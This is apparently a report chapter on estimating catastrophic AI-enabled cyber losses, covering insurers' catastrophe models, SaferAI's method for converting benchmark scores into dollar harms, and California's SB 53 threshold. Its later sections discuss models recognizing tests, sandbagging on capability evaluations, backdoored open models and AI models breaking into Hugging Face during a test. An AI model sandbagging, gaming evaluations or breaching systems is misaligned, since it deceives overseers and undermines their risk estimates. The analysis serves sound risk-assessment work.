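Insurers already estimate what it would cost if attackers wiped the data of one company, or of thousands at once. Cyber insurance is therefore the closest existing guide to insuring AI failures. Many businesses rely on the same few suppliers, so a single failure can hit all of them. Attackers change their methods when a defense works. Software changes every month, and the record of very large losses is short. Johansmeyer (2024), in *How Cyber Model Vendors See Their Role*, counts only sixteen major cyber events since 1999, with inflation-adjusted economic losses of between $800 million and $65 billion each. The largest event accounts for about a quarter of their total losses.

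### A map of shared technology

A cyber catastrophe model has the same basic parts as a hurricane model, but companies are exposed to the same event because they share technology rather than a location. A hotel in Miami and a bank in Oslo face the same outage if they rent computers from the same cloud provider. The modeler therefore needs to know which software and cloud services each insured company uses, as well as its revenue, industry and country.

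The model then simulates events that spread through this map, and estimates what share of companies each event reaches and how much each of those companies loses. *Behind the Firewall* (2025), a study by the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, attributes most of the largest simulated losses to malware that exploits a common flaw, long outages at cloud providers, and mass data theft. The newest version of CyberCube's model also estimates how much good security reduces the losses from a very large attack, according to InsurTech Insights' *CyberCube Launches Portfolio Manager Version 6*.

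Suppose 4,000 insured companies use a cloud provider that goes down for 36 hours, and 1,200 of them have no fallback. Each of those 1,200 loses $50,000 of profit an hour, or $1.8 million in total. Their policies exclude losses from the first 12 hours, the "waiting period", and pay at most $1 million per company. Each company loses $1.2 million after the waiting period, so its insurer pays the full $1 million. The total economic loss is $2.16 billion and the insured loss is $1.2 billion. If the provider recovers after 12 hours, the companies still lose $720 million but the insurers pay nothing. The outage causes no property damage in either case.

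Insurers often don't know which cloud providers their customers rely on, which this calculation requires. In 2022, Britain's insurance supervisor asked insurers for this information. *Insurance Stress Test 2022 feedback* (Gerken, 2023) reports that they could provide it for only a quarter of policies, and that some of their answers seemed to come from a modeling firm's market-share assumptions. Modelers instead use data they do have, such as a company's revenue. Coalition, a cyber insurer with an interest in promoting its own model, warns that such substitutes can distort or inflate the simulated losses.

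### Three models, one portfolio

*Behind the Firewall* built a portfolio to represent the world's cyber insurance in 2024 and ran the three longest-established models on it. The losses below are insured losses in billions of dollars.

| Region | Return period | CyberCube | Guidewire Cyence | Moody's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 50 years | 24.9 | 9.3 | 6.7 |
| World | 200 years | 45.6 | 24.1 | 20.1 |
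| North America | 50 years | 15.5 | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| North America | 200 years | 29.3 | 15.6 | 13.5 |
| Europe | 200 years | 7.8 | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| Asia-Pacific | 200 years | 8.9 | 2.3 | 5.1 |

CyberCube's estimate of the worldwide loss with a 1-in-50 chance of being reached or exceeded each year is 3.7 times Moody's. For the 1-in-200 loss, it is 2.3 times Moody's. For a law with a fixed dollar threshold, the relevant comparison is how likely each model considers the same loss. A worldwide loss of at least roughly $24 billion to $25 billion has about a 1-in-50 chance each year in CyberCube's model and a 1-in-200 chance in Cyence's. The two models' probabilities also differ fourfold for a North American loss of about $15.5 billion.

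The models differ because their makers have no cyber catastrophe large enough to calibrate them on, so they rely on expert judgment about how far an attack would spread. That judgment can change substantially between versions. Guy Carpenter's *Refocusing the Lens* (2024) reports that Cyence removed some of its most severe events because it no longer found them plausible, while CyberCube decided that its worst events would hit more companies. Guy Carpenter had found in 2023 that results were "gradually converging", according to Carrier Management (2023), but a year later it wrote that the losses were "not necessarily converging". *Cyber risk within capital models* points out that the expert judgments inside these models can be opaque, so users may not be able to tell why a result has changed.

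Estimates for the United States vary similarly. Guy Carpenter and CyberCube's *Looking Beyond the Clouds* (2019) put the American industry's 100-year loss at $14.6 billion. Guy Carpenter (2025), using Cyence's model, put it at $9.9 billion, even though the market had grown much larger. The older estimate covers all catastrophe losses in a year and the newer one covers a single event, but that probably explains only part of the gap, because one very large event usually causes most of the losses in such a year.

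The 2019 curve is also surprisingly flat. Insurance Journal's *When Billion Dollar Cyber Losses Strike* (2019) puts the 200-year loss at just over $16 billion, only about 10% more than the 100-year loss. Policy limits can flatten a curve this way because an insurer stops paying at the limit even if the damage continues. A curve for property damage would not be capped by policy limits.

The British supervisor's exercise came closer to the legal question because it specified the event and asked insurers how likely it was. Gerken reports that for a seven-day worldwide cloud outage, the middle half of the estimates ranged from once in 50 years to once in 475 years. If a regulator treated a 1% annual chance as "material", the outage would qualify under some insurers' estimates but not others. Most of the insurers had used at least one of the outside models, so their estimates were not independent.

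### What large events turned out to cost

In June 2017, attackers hid the NotPetya malware in an update to Ukrainian tax software. It spread by itself and made data unrecoverable at companies around the world. More than a year later, a White House estimate of over $10 billion in total damage became public. The insured loss was more than $3 billion, according to Insurance Business' *The US$50 billion claim keeping insurers awake*. This roughly matches Guy Carpenter's description of its $9.9 billion event as 2.5 to 3 times NotPetya's insured loss, which implies an insured loss of $3.3 billion to $4 billion in 2025 terms.

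The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion for NotPetya under its property policies, but its insurers argued that the attack was an act of war and didn't settle until January 2024. Property policies usually cover lost income as well as damage, so Merck's claim doesn't show how much property NotPetya destroyed. But property damage would have reached $1 billion if it made up just a tenth of the White House total, and NotPetya wiped data on a huge number of computers. If a frontier model had launched NotPetya without human supervision, the attack would probably have crossed SB 53's threshold even without counting lost sales.

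In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed more than 8 million Windows machines. Within about a week, CyberCube estimated the insured loss at $400 million to $1.5 billion. Guy Carpenter reports that losses grew less than insurers had first expected because 90% of systems were working again within 12 hours, about as long as a typical insurance policy's waiting period. More than two years later, estimates of the economic loss still range from $1.7 billion to tens of billions. The outage would probably not have fallen under SB 53. The update stopped computers from starting but did not erase what was on them, so there was little property damage. It was also an accident, which SB 53 does not cover.

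A cyberattack stopped car production at Jaguar Land Rover for about five weeks from September 2025. Less than two months after the attack, the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that grades cyber events, estimated the cost to the UK economy at £1.9 billion, or about $2.5 billion. Its range was £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, depending on how quickly production recovered. The company reportedly had no cyber policy in force, so insurers bore little of the loss. Most of the cost came from lost car production and lost orders for parts. An AI agent that caused the same shutdown would cross the property threshold only if much of that lost business counted as property.

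Losses in 2026 may be even harder to determine. Hinton (2026), in *German Cyber Attack Losses Now Come With A Range*, reports that Bitkom, a German technology association, used to publish a single annual figure for the cost of data theft, espionage and sabotage to German industry, but in 2026 gave a range of €211 billion to €270.8 billion. The share of companies that could confirm a successful attack had fallen from 87% to 67%, and most of the rest suspected one but couldn't prove it. The top of the range includes some of these suspected attacks. These are annual national totals, but a developer would face the same difficulty if it had to decide within days whether losses from one incident had passed $1 billion.

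Insured losses are a poor measure of damage in all these cases. *Behind the Firewall* lists about 63,000 affected organizations and a preliminary insured loss of $50 million for the 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments. For the MOVEit breach, it lists an insured loss ten times as large, $500 million, but only about 2,620 affected organizations, a twenty-fourth as many. Policy wording can also change the insured loss without changing the damage to victims. Insurance Insider US reports a CyberCube finding that the strictest wording alone could remove more than half of the American insurance industry's 100-year loss.

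No event has yet been large enough to test the upper end of the models. Howden Re's *Cygenesis* (2026) compares cyber losses with a curve based on CyberCube's model. On that curve, cyber insurers' losses should be as large a share of premiums as property insurers' losses in the worst hurricane years once every 10 to 18 years, on average. No cyber year has come close, but even if the curve is right, the chance of avoiding such a year from 2017 to 2025 was between 39% and 60%, so the absence of one is no reason to reject the curve.

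### How modelers add AI

The simplest change is an increase in the number of attacks. In Actuarial Review's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink*, Matthew Berninger, a cyber analyst who used to test companies' defenses by breaking in, gives the example of an attacker who goes from 10 attacks a week to 100 with AI's help. Howden Re expects AI to raise the frequency of losses more than the size of each one. CyberCube's model already has a "High" frequency setting for periods when attacks become easier to launch, and the company's *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* (2026) suggests that the arrival of Anthropic's Mythos model may have started such a period.

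More attacks don't necessarily make a billion-dollar incident more likely, because many small attacks can add up to billions in losses without counting as one incident, like the 40,000 frauds in the earlier example. Modelers are only starting to simulate campaigns in which one attacker hits many companies. The Cyber Industry Steering Group's *Multi-client targeted attacks*, a white paper by insurers and modelers, calls these campaigns the "missing link" of cyber catastrophe models.

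AI could also make each attack more successful. During the 2017 breach of the credit bureau Equifax, only 265 of the intruders' 9,000 database queries returned personal information. A modeler quoted in Actuarial Review expects AI to find such data much faster. AI-written malware that keeps changing its own code could also stay hidden longer. Modelers can represent both effects by increasing how far an attack spreads or how much each victim loses. Such increases matter more for the threshold, since an attack that would have destroyed $600 million of property would pass $1 billion if it reached twice as many similar companies.

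The third possibility is that an AI provider becomes a single point of failure. If thousands of companies run customer service or coding through one hosted model, an outage would stop that work at all of them. A backdoor in an open model would enter the systems of every company that downloaded it. In 2025 both CyberCube and Cyence told Guy Carpenter that AI was not yet a single point of failure, because too few companies depended on it for enough of their revenue.

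That judgment may already be out of date, given how much of the market three providers now hold. A study of 91 of the largest American companies (Hinton, 2026, *Swiss Re*) finds that 69% listed AI and new technology as a risk in their 2026 filings, up from 40% in 2019. The filings suggest that AI now matters to many industries that had barely mentioned it, including airlines and food producers. They are weak evidence of concentration, however, because a company can list a risk without depending on any one provider.

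An outage at an AI provider would be fairly easy to add to a cyber model, because it resembles a cloud outage. But such an outage would be largely irrelevant to SB 53, since most of the cost would be lost income and most outages are accidents. A backdoored model that deleted its users' data would be much closer to the law's definition, but modelers have no history of such events to estimate their frequency from.

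CyberCube built a grid of six types of AI loss event by eleven types of insurance policy. It left every square blank for each insurer to fill in from its own policies (Hinton, 2026, *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map*). This is sensible for an insurer that wants to find its hidden exposure, but the grid gives no probabilities and does not cover property damage.

### Good for ranking, weaker for one threshold

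Modelers have a reasonable defense. Insurers mainly use these models to measure their own exposure, and a model can show that too many of an insurer's customers depend on one cloud provider even if nobody knows how often that provider will fail. One modeler told Johansmeyer that the models are being "scapegoated". Insurers who won't share their claims data also have weak grounds for complaining that a model doesn't match their claims. All five modelers he interviewed complained of a lack of data from insurers, and three said specifically that insurers don't share enough of it.

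The CyberCube, Moody's and Cyence models rank some risks the same way. In all three, most of the loss is in North America, and malware causes larger losses than data theft. But cloud losses are about as severe as malware losses in CyberCube's model and much lower in Moody's. The models also rank regions differently. At the 200-year return period, Asia-Pacific has larger losses than Europe in CyberCube's and Moody's models, but less than half of Europe's in Cyence's. An insurer that used only one model to decide where to reduce its exposure could therefore choose the wrong region.

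Experience will not settle these disagreements soon. Each year without a major cyber event is informative, as Stephen Clark of Cyence argues in *Behind the Firewall*, but it provides only weak evidence, as it does for AI losses. If one model gives a certain loss a 1-in-50 chance each year and another gives it 1 in 200, it would take nearly 200 years without that loss to favor the second model by 20 to 1.

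However, $1 billion is far below the losses on which the models disagree most. *Behind the Firewall* estimates that companies' lost income from their own shutdowns makes up 13% to 46% of a 200-year loss, and lost income from suppliers' shutdowns another 17% to 35%. Even if both shares are at their highest, 19% of the loss remains, which is $3.8 billion under the lowest worldwide estimate of $20.1 billion. Some of this remainder is the cost of investigations and ransoms, which may not be property damage, and it could come from more than one event. But only about a quarter of it would need to be property damage to reach $1 billion. All three models are therefore consistent with at least a 1-in-200 annual chance of more than $1 billion in property damage from cyber events worldwide.

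The worldwide chance of a qualifying loss covers every attacker and every tool, whereas SB 53 concerns one developer's AI model. If that chance is 1% a year and a particular AI model would materially contribute to one in ten such losses, the risk from that model is about 0.1% a year. If it would contribute to one in a thousand, the risk is about 0.001%. A cyber catastrophe model can't estimate that share, because it doesn't simulate what attackers could do with and without a particular AI model.

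## Can test results for an AI model be turned into a loss estimate?

Cyber catastrophe models estimate how often attacks cause very large losses, but not how much one AI model adds to that risk. AI developers know much more about what their models can do, but they mostly describe the possible harm in words. In December 2025, SaferAI, a research organization, published two papers on how to convert test scores into dollars. The method estimates the expected annual harm from a kind of attack. That figure can double without changing the chance that a single incident causes more than $1 billion of property damage.

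### What developers measure now

Most large developers use if-then rules, under which they add specified safeguards if tests show that a model has a particular dangerous ability. When a company writes such a rule, it argues that the ability could lead to a catastrophe. After that, it only has to check whether a model has the ability.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The dollar figure is at least 200 times the threshold in the state laws, and it covers all economic damage, not just property. An attack that caused $50 billion in damage would fall short of that figure even if its property damage alone were many times California's threshold. The framework also doesn't use the figure in any calculation. It sets its cyber thresholds by ability,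 such as whether a model can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, a decision that doesn't require a loss estimate.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework came closer to measuring uplift. Its cyber threshold was enough help with high-impact attacks to cause severe additional expected harm, but it described that harm in words rather than numbers. xAI's August 2025 framework used the same $1 billion figure as the laws. It focused on requests that carried a foreseeable and non-trivial risk of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. But its release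 test required only that the model answer fewer than one in 20 of a set of dangerous requests. A refusal rate can't show whether the answers the model does give would lead to $1 million or $10 billion in damage.

Anthropic sets a much higher bar for "catastrophic risk" in its own policy than in the definition it recommends to lawmakers. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, reserves the term for the most severe harms, such as existential threats. A footnote declines to adopt any statutory definition and leaves SB 53 to a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic published that framework on December 19, 2025, and it was the first such plan from a major developer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) recommended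 that future legislation use a definition in line with SB 53's billion-dollar definition.

The difference affects which risks get the most attention. The voluntary policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but none for cyberattacks, which could more obviously cause a billion dollars of property damage. The compliance framework does cover cyberattacks. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* calls it odd that the company's August 2026 risk report leaves cyber out of its core threats. The argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, which Mowshowitz says he understands, works under Anthropic's definition but not under California's.

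The August report outlines a way to calculate the expected harm from misaligned models as a sum over several kinds of misbehavior, with each kind split into factors to multiply together. But it rates most of the factors in words such as "low" and "very low". The product of three "low" factors is one in a million if "low" means 1%, and one in a thousand if it means 10%. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's overall rating for this risk rose from "very low" in February to "low" in August, but the ratings don't show whether the company thinks the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

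The tests behind these ratings are also becoming less informative. According to the August report, as quoted by Axios, its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside evaluation of the February report, found that Claude Opus 4.6 was already too capable for most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work to be informative. Anthropic therefore based its conclusion about the model's abilities mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

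*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 developers' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Those industries had decades to develop their methods, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so the scores are best read as showing how far the frameworks fell short of the criteria in late 2025.

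### From a test score to a sum of money

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) argues that if-then rules measure only the source of a risk. A company that never estimates the risk itself can't say how much a safeguard reduces it. The paper proposes a six-step method, which *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies to cyberattacks.

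The first step is to choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. For cyberattacks, these categories allow about 560 combinations. The researchers kept nine, favoring attacks that were common in the past, realistic, and likely to benefit from AI. The nine include amateur phishing, ransomware, sabotage of infrastructure, and espionage by the most capable states.

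The second step splits each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Multiplying these four factors gives the expected harm per year. The researchers then divide the chance of success into the stages of an attack, using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics. Because an attacker has to complete every stage, the researchers estimate the chance of completing each one, assuming the previous stage succeeded, and multiply these chances together. Sometimes either of two techniques can complete a stage. If phishing works 30% of the time and exploiting a software flaw works 20% of the time, and the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2, or 44%.

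In the third step, the researchers estimated every factor assuming attackers get no useful help from AI. They took these baseline figures from police, government agencies, security companies and the press, and a specialist reviewed each scenario. The data are poor because attackers don't publish their failures and victims often conceal attacks.

The fourth step is to pick tests that could indicate how much a model would help. The cyber paper uses two. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards.

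In the fifth step, experts connect the tests to the factors. For example, they estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to an AI model is to develop a particular piece of malware if a given task is the hardest the model can reliably solve. They repeat the estimate for five tasks of increasing difficulty, so one ransomware scenario with ten factors required 50 estimates from each expert. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The experts first answered alone, then discussed their reasons in a workshop led by experienced forecasters, then answered again.

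The last step combines the experts' answers in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each factor depends on the test score and on the factors that lead into it. A computer fits a distribution to every estimate. It then repeatedly picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's distributions, and calculates the expected harm. Drawing all the values in each run from one expert preserves any tendency of that expert to be pessimistic or optimistic throughout.

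The result is a range of possible values for the average annual loss, which is easy to mistake for an exceedance-probability curve. Clark's hypothetical property insurer loses an average of $9 million a year. If experts had known that average exactly, this method would have given a single value, but the insurer would still have had a 1% chance of losing more than $118 million. Murray and colleagues give as a sample result that "we can be 90% confident that the expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion". Even if that were true of a model, we could not work out from it the chance of a single billion-dollar incident, because the damage could come from thousands of small ones.

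The methodology paper says the method will probably underestimate total risk when losses have a fat tail, and recommends modeling the tail separately. The cyber paper adds that damage per attack probably has a fat tail, and that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that damage exceeds a given sum.

### What the human and simulated experts estimated

The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They assessed only one of the nine scenarios, in which a group in the middle of a five-level scale of attackers uses ransomware against small companies. For the other eight, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 with five expert personas, such as a specialist in simulated attacks on large companies. One human expert checked the model's answers for implausible values.

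In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI models of late 2025 raised the expected harm above the baseline, with the largest increase in amateur phishing. A hypothetical model that could solve every task in both tests raised the estimates further. In some scenarios the increase came mainly from more attackers, and in others from more successful or more damaging attacks.

In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the expected harm fell. The simulated experts reasoned that current AI tools would slow skilled attackers down or mislead them. That may be right, but part of the fall came from the width of their ranges. The method estimates the average of an unbounded quantity, such as damage, from its lowest value *a*, most likely value *m* and highest value *b*:

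average = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6

Suppose the baseline damage from an attack has a low of $0.4 million, a most likely value of $1 million and a high of $19.6 million, which gives an average of $4 million. If a simulated expert keeps the same most likely value but gives a range from $0.5 million to $3 million, the average drops to $1.25 million. The AI model would appear to have made attacks much less harmful, when the average fell only because the simulated expert gave less weight to the worst cases.

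Murray and colleagues could compare human and simulated experts on the small-company ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compounded, so the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated one. If the humans were closer to the truth, the results for the other eight scenarios could be far too low.

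The humans also disagreed with each other, mostly about quantities, and they disagreed more when they had to imagine a model that could solve harder tasks. Their average for total risk was above the middle half of the results. A few extreme answers can have this effect. If eight experts think that a model doubles the harm and a ninth thinks it multiplies the harm by 100, none of them believes the average, which is about 13-fold.

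Ideally, an expert whose answer is far from everyone else's would also give a wide range. The correlation between an answer's distance from the others and the width of its range was 0.38 on average, and only 0.08 for one expert. Another expert gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. These results support Murray and colleagues' advice against using their exact figures for decisions.

### From attempts to a billion dollars

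The same factors can produce the probability needed under a law with a fixed threshold if the share of successful attacks that cost more than $1 billion replaces the average damage. In the invented example below, criminals try to wipe the data that large cloud companies store for their customers, and the damage includes only property damage.

| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
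| Attempts per year | 40 | 60 |
| Chance of getting into the company's systems | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of then reaching customers' data | 25% | 40% |
| Chance of then destroying the data and its backups | 10% | 15% |
| Successful attacks per year | 0.2 | 1.08 |
| Share of successes that cost more than $1 billion | 1% | 1% |
| Losses above $1 billion per year | 0.002 | 0.0108 |
| Annual chance of at least one | 0.20% | 1.07% |

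The model raises no factor by more than 60%, but together the increases make a billion-dollar loss 5.4 times as frequent. If 99% of successful attacks cost $20 million and 1% cost $2 billion, the average successful attack costs about $40 million. Expected harm also rises 5.4-fold, from $8 million to $43 million a year.

The two measures rise together in this example only because the model helps equally with small and large attacks of one kind. Suppose criminals also carry out 25 successful ransomware attacks a year on smaller companies. Each attack costs $20 million and could never cost $1 billion.

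| | Expected harm per year | Annual chance of a loss above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| No help from the model | $508 million | 0.20% |
| The model doubles the ransomware attacks | $1,008 million | 0.20% |
| The model helps only with attacks on cloud companies | $543 million | 1.07% |

A model that doubles the amount of ransomware raises expected harm above $1 billion a year without changing the chance of a billion-dollar incident. A model that helps only with attacks on cloud companies raises expected harm by 7%, which would be hard to notice in crime statistics, but makes a billion-dollar incident more than five times as likely. The second model matters more under a law with a single-incident threshold, even though the first may well do more harm overall.

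### How much of the risk belongs to the model?

SB 53 covers a risk only if the model would "materially contribute" to the loss. In the cloud example, the annual chance of a billion-dollar loss is 1.07% with the model and 0.20% without it. If "contribute" means that attackers used the model, the developer's figure is the full 1.07%, assuming that all the attackers use it. If it means that the loss would not have happened without the model, the figure is the added 0.87 percentage points. About 81% of the billion-dollar losses expected with the model (0.0088 of 0.0108 a year) would not happen without it.

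The result also depends on what "without the model" means. SaferAI compares a model with having no useful AI. A developer might prefer to compare its model with rival models that attackers can already get. If ten companies offer equally capable models, removing any one of them would hardly slow attackers. Each company could therefore report an uplift close to zero, even though the ten models together had raised the annual chance from 0.20% to 1.07%.

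Anthropic calls the comparison with rivals a marginal risk analysis. In its policy, the company promises to acknowledge significant risks in absolute terms even when its own marginal contribution is small. It also requires approval from its board and an independent trust when marginal analysis plays a major part in a decision to proceed. Reporting both absolute and marginal risk is the right approach for SB 53 too. Under the act, a developer can't excuse dangerous information from its model on the grounds that a rival's chatbot gives the same information. This suggests that legislators did not want a company's risk to be discounted because others had created the same one. But the act has no equally clear rule for attacks that a model carries out itself.

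The best evidence of uplift would come from controlled studies in which some people attempt a task with a model and others without one. Such studies are expensive and measure only models that already exist. Nobody can run a realistic one with a hostile state's best hackers, so estimates for the most capable attackers will still depend on expert judgment.

### Puzzles and real attacks

The link between a test score and a real attack is weakest in the scenario with the largest estimated uplift. The simulated experts expected AI to help amateur phishers most, because models can collect information about a target and write a convincing personal message. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests a model's ability to deceive people, so the estimators had to guess that ability from the model's skill at solving hacking puzzles and exploiting software flaws.

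The tests also went out of date quickly. When Murray and colleagues ran their calculations in October 2025, they took 55% as the best result on Cybench and treated a perfect score as hypothetical. Claude Mythos Preview reached 100% by April 2026, according to *Overview*, a summary of the model's technical documentation. It also succeeded 84% of the time on a separate test of exploiting the Firefox browser, compared with 15.2% for Opus 4.6. Any later model that is better at hacking would also score 100% on Cybench, so the factors linked to Cybench could not rise further. Researchers would have to choose a harder test and ask the experts to start again.

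Test scores measure the capability of attackers' tools but don't account for how defenders respond. SaferAI's scenarios leave out new defenses because attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. That assumption could make the estimates too high. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners so that they could use it for defense, and criminals can't exploit a flaw that defenders have already repaired.

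Records of actual misuse could help check the estimates. Anthropic (2026) describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, fraud and surveillance. Only one involved either of its most powerful models, Fable and Mythos. This could mean that safeguards and restricted access worked, or that criminals found cheaper models good enough. Either way, the score of a company's best model may be a poor guide to what attackers are using that year. The report covers only operations that Anthropic noticed.

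### Safeguards and missing scenarios

SaferAI assumes that attackers have full use of a model's abilities, much as a fire underwriter estimates the maximum foreseeable loss by assuming the sprinklers are off. Murray and colleagues justify SaferAI's assumption by noting that determined attackers can still get around most safeguards. They suggest that later versions multiply the risk by the probability that an attacker gets access.

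Multiplying the risk by the share of attackers who get past the safeguards works only if getting past them is unrelated to an attacker's skill. Suppose safeguards stop nine attackers out of ten. Multiplying cuts the estimated risk by 90%. But the attacker who gets through is probably among the most skilled. If such attackers would have caused four-fifths of the billion-dollar losses, the safeguards reduce the chance of crossing the threshold by only about a fifth.

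Safeguards can also be off while the developer believes they are working. The Next Web reports that Anthropic left its bioweapon filters off for 133 million chats with contractors over 11 months. Lab tests of how well the filters resist attack would not have revealed this. An estimate of access needs to account for the developer's mistakes as well as outsiders' attempts to get around the safeguards.

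The choice of scenarios may matter even more for a $1 billion threshold. In cyber insurers' models, most of the largest losses come from events that hit many companies at once, such as malware that exploits a common flaw. None of SaferAI's nine scenarios is like this. A ransomware attack on one small company will never cost $1 billion, no matter how many other companies the attackers hit afterward. Of the nine, sabotage of large infrastructure and ransomware against a very large company look like the most plausible ways to cross the threshold in a single incident. The selection favored attacks with a long history, which makes sense for estimating total crime but leaves out much of the range of rare events that cause the largest losses.

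All nine scenarios also begin with a human attacker, while SB 53 covers cyberattacks only when a model acts without meaningful human supervision. Murray and colleagues recognized that their selection might miss new kinds of attack, such as an AI agent that spreads AI-driven malware to self-driving cars, but argued that these would probably be a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. Within eight months, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face during a test, with no human attacker. The known damage was small, so new kinds of attack may still prove to be a small part of the risk in dollars, but none of the nine scenarios describes this type of event.

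### When a model recognizes the test

A model's score is useful only if the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that AI systems may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. This problem is most serious for alignment evaluations, which test how a model tends to behave. Those tendencies matter most for losses that a model might cause without human direction.

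Good behavior in a test is much weaker evidence if the model suspects it is being tested, even though the suspicion may not change how it behaves. Suppose a model does nothing harmful in 1,000 test runs. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful behavior is 0.3%. If the model showed suspicion in 96% of the runs, the remaining 40 give a bound of about 7%, more than 20 times as high. Even that bound holds only if, in those 40 runs, the model wasn't suspicious without showing it.

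Anthropic's August 2026 risk report depends heavily on the claim that its models probably can't misbehave without the company noticing. Much of the rest of the argument uses the lack of observed sabotage as evidence that there is none. If the claim about detection is wrong, many of the "low" ratings lose their support together.

SaferAI's method has the same weakness with capability tests. If a model deliberately performs badly on a test (sandbagging), the experts will underestimate every factor that depends on its score. Murray and colleagues expect the probability of such underestimates to influence the result more than any other parameter. Suppose that in the cloud example, the true number of attempts, the chance of passing each of the three stages and the share of losses above $1 billion are all twice the estimates. The annual chance of a billion-dollar loss would then be 29%, not 1.07%.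 Because these errors have a common cause, they would not partly cancel out as independent errors would.

Scores can also be too high. If the models that broke into Hugging Face had used the test answers without anyone noticing, their score would have overstated their skill at the tested tasks, although the break-in showed considerable hacking skill. Developers need to read what a model did during a test as well as record its score.

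### What a published estimate makes possible

SaferAI's main defense of its numbers is that other people can find the mistakes in them. Murray and colleagues tested this on a small scale. They secretly changed three of the 12 probabilities in a baseline scenario, along with the reasons for them, and sent it to an expert for review. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer and used figures for attacks without AI, which experts already know a good deal about. It doesn't show that a reviewer could spot a wrong estimate of what a future model will do.

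Numerical estimates can also be publicly shown to be wrong. The methodology paper mentions a forecast that ransomware groups will carry out substantially more double-extortion attacks, in which they steal and encrypt data, once models can solve all of BountyBench. Security companies should be able to see an increase that large. If it doesn't appear, the researchers will have to revise the scenario. But attackers, defenses and AI models all change at once, so even an accurate forecast would not prove that AI caused the increase. Frequent ransomware attacks also provide little evidence about rare losses above $1 billion.

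For those, a developer could combine the two kinds of model. SaferAI's method would estimate how much an AI model increases the number of attempts and their chance of success, and a cyber catastrophe model would estimate how often a successful attack causes enormous damage. Each would provide what the other most lacks, but the combined estimate would be subject to the errors of both. Leading cyber models differ about fourfold on the probability of some large losses, and human and simulated experts sometimes differed more than tenfold on how much AI increases the risk. If both errors were in the same direction, the combined estimate could be wrong by a factor of 40.

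An estimate that uncertain can't settle whether a risk close to 1% a year is "material". But it can show which figure people disagree about, whereas a developer that reports only a "low" risk gives critics no figures to dispute. In the cloud example, a critic might accept every figure except the assumption that one successful attack in 100 costs more than $1 billion. If the critic thinks one in 1,000 is more realistic, the annual chance falls from 1.07% to 0.11%, and both sides know they need better evidence on how far the damage from such attacks spreads.

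## Can underwriters put figures on AI disasters that have never happened?

Underwriters, who decide which risks an insurer will cover and at what price, already estimate the damage from attacks that nobody has carried out. The US Treasury requires them to do this every year for terrorism. In 2026 it asked what they would have to pay if terrorists destroyed a group of data centers and shut down a large cloud provider on the same day. They estimated the loss from that attack but not its probability. Researchers have proposed estimating both the loss and the probability for AI from repeated exercises like this, from the price of catastrophe bonds, or from an insurer that would have to pay for the largest losses itself.

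### An attack on Data Center Alley

After September 2001, insurers pulled back from covering terrorism, and Congress created a program in which the federal government shares the largest losses. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the program was due to expire at the end of 2005. By then, insurers were supposed to have gathered data and built enough capacity to manage without it. Congress has kept extending it, most recently to the end of 2027.

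Each spring the US Treasury collects data from insurers in its terrorism risk insurance program. The Treasury's *2026 Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Data Call* (2026) requires most of them to report, and all but the small ones must also estimate their losses from an invented attack, which changes every year. The form for large insurers, the Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026), describes this year's attack. Terrorists seize a cargo jet with full tanks as it leaves Dulles airport and blow it up 70 meters above Ashburn, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers. The blast hits eleven data centers and an electricity substation. At the same moment, malware that the group planted earlier disables a large cloud provider across the United States. A quarter of the provider's services return after 18 hours, another quarter after 36 hours,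 the third after three days and the last after a week.

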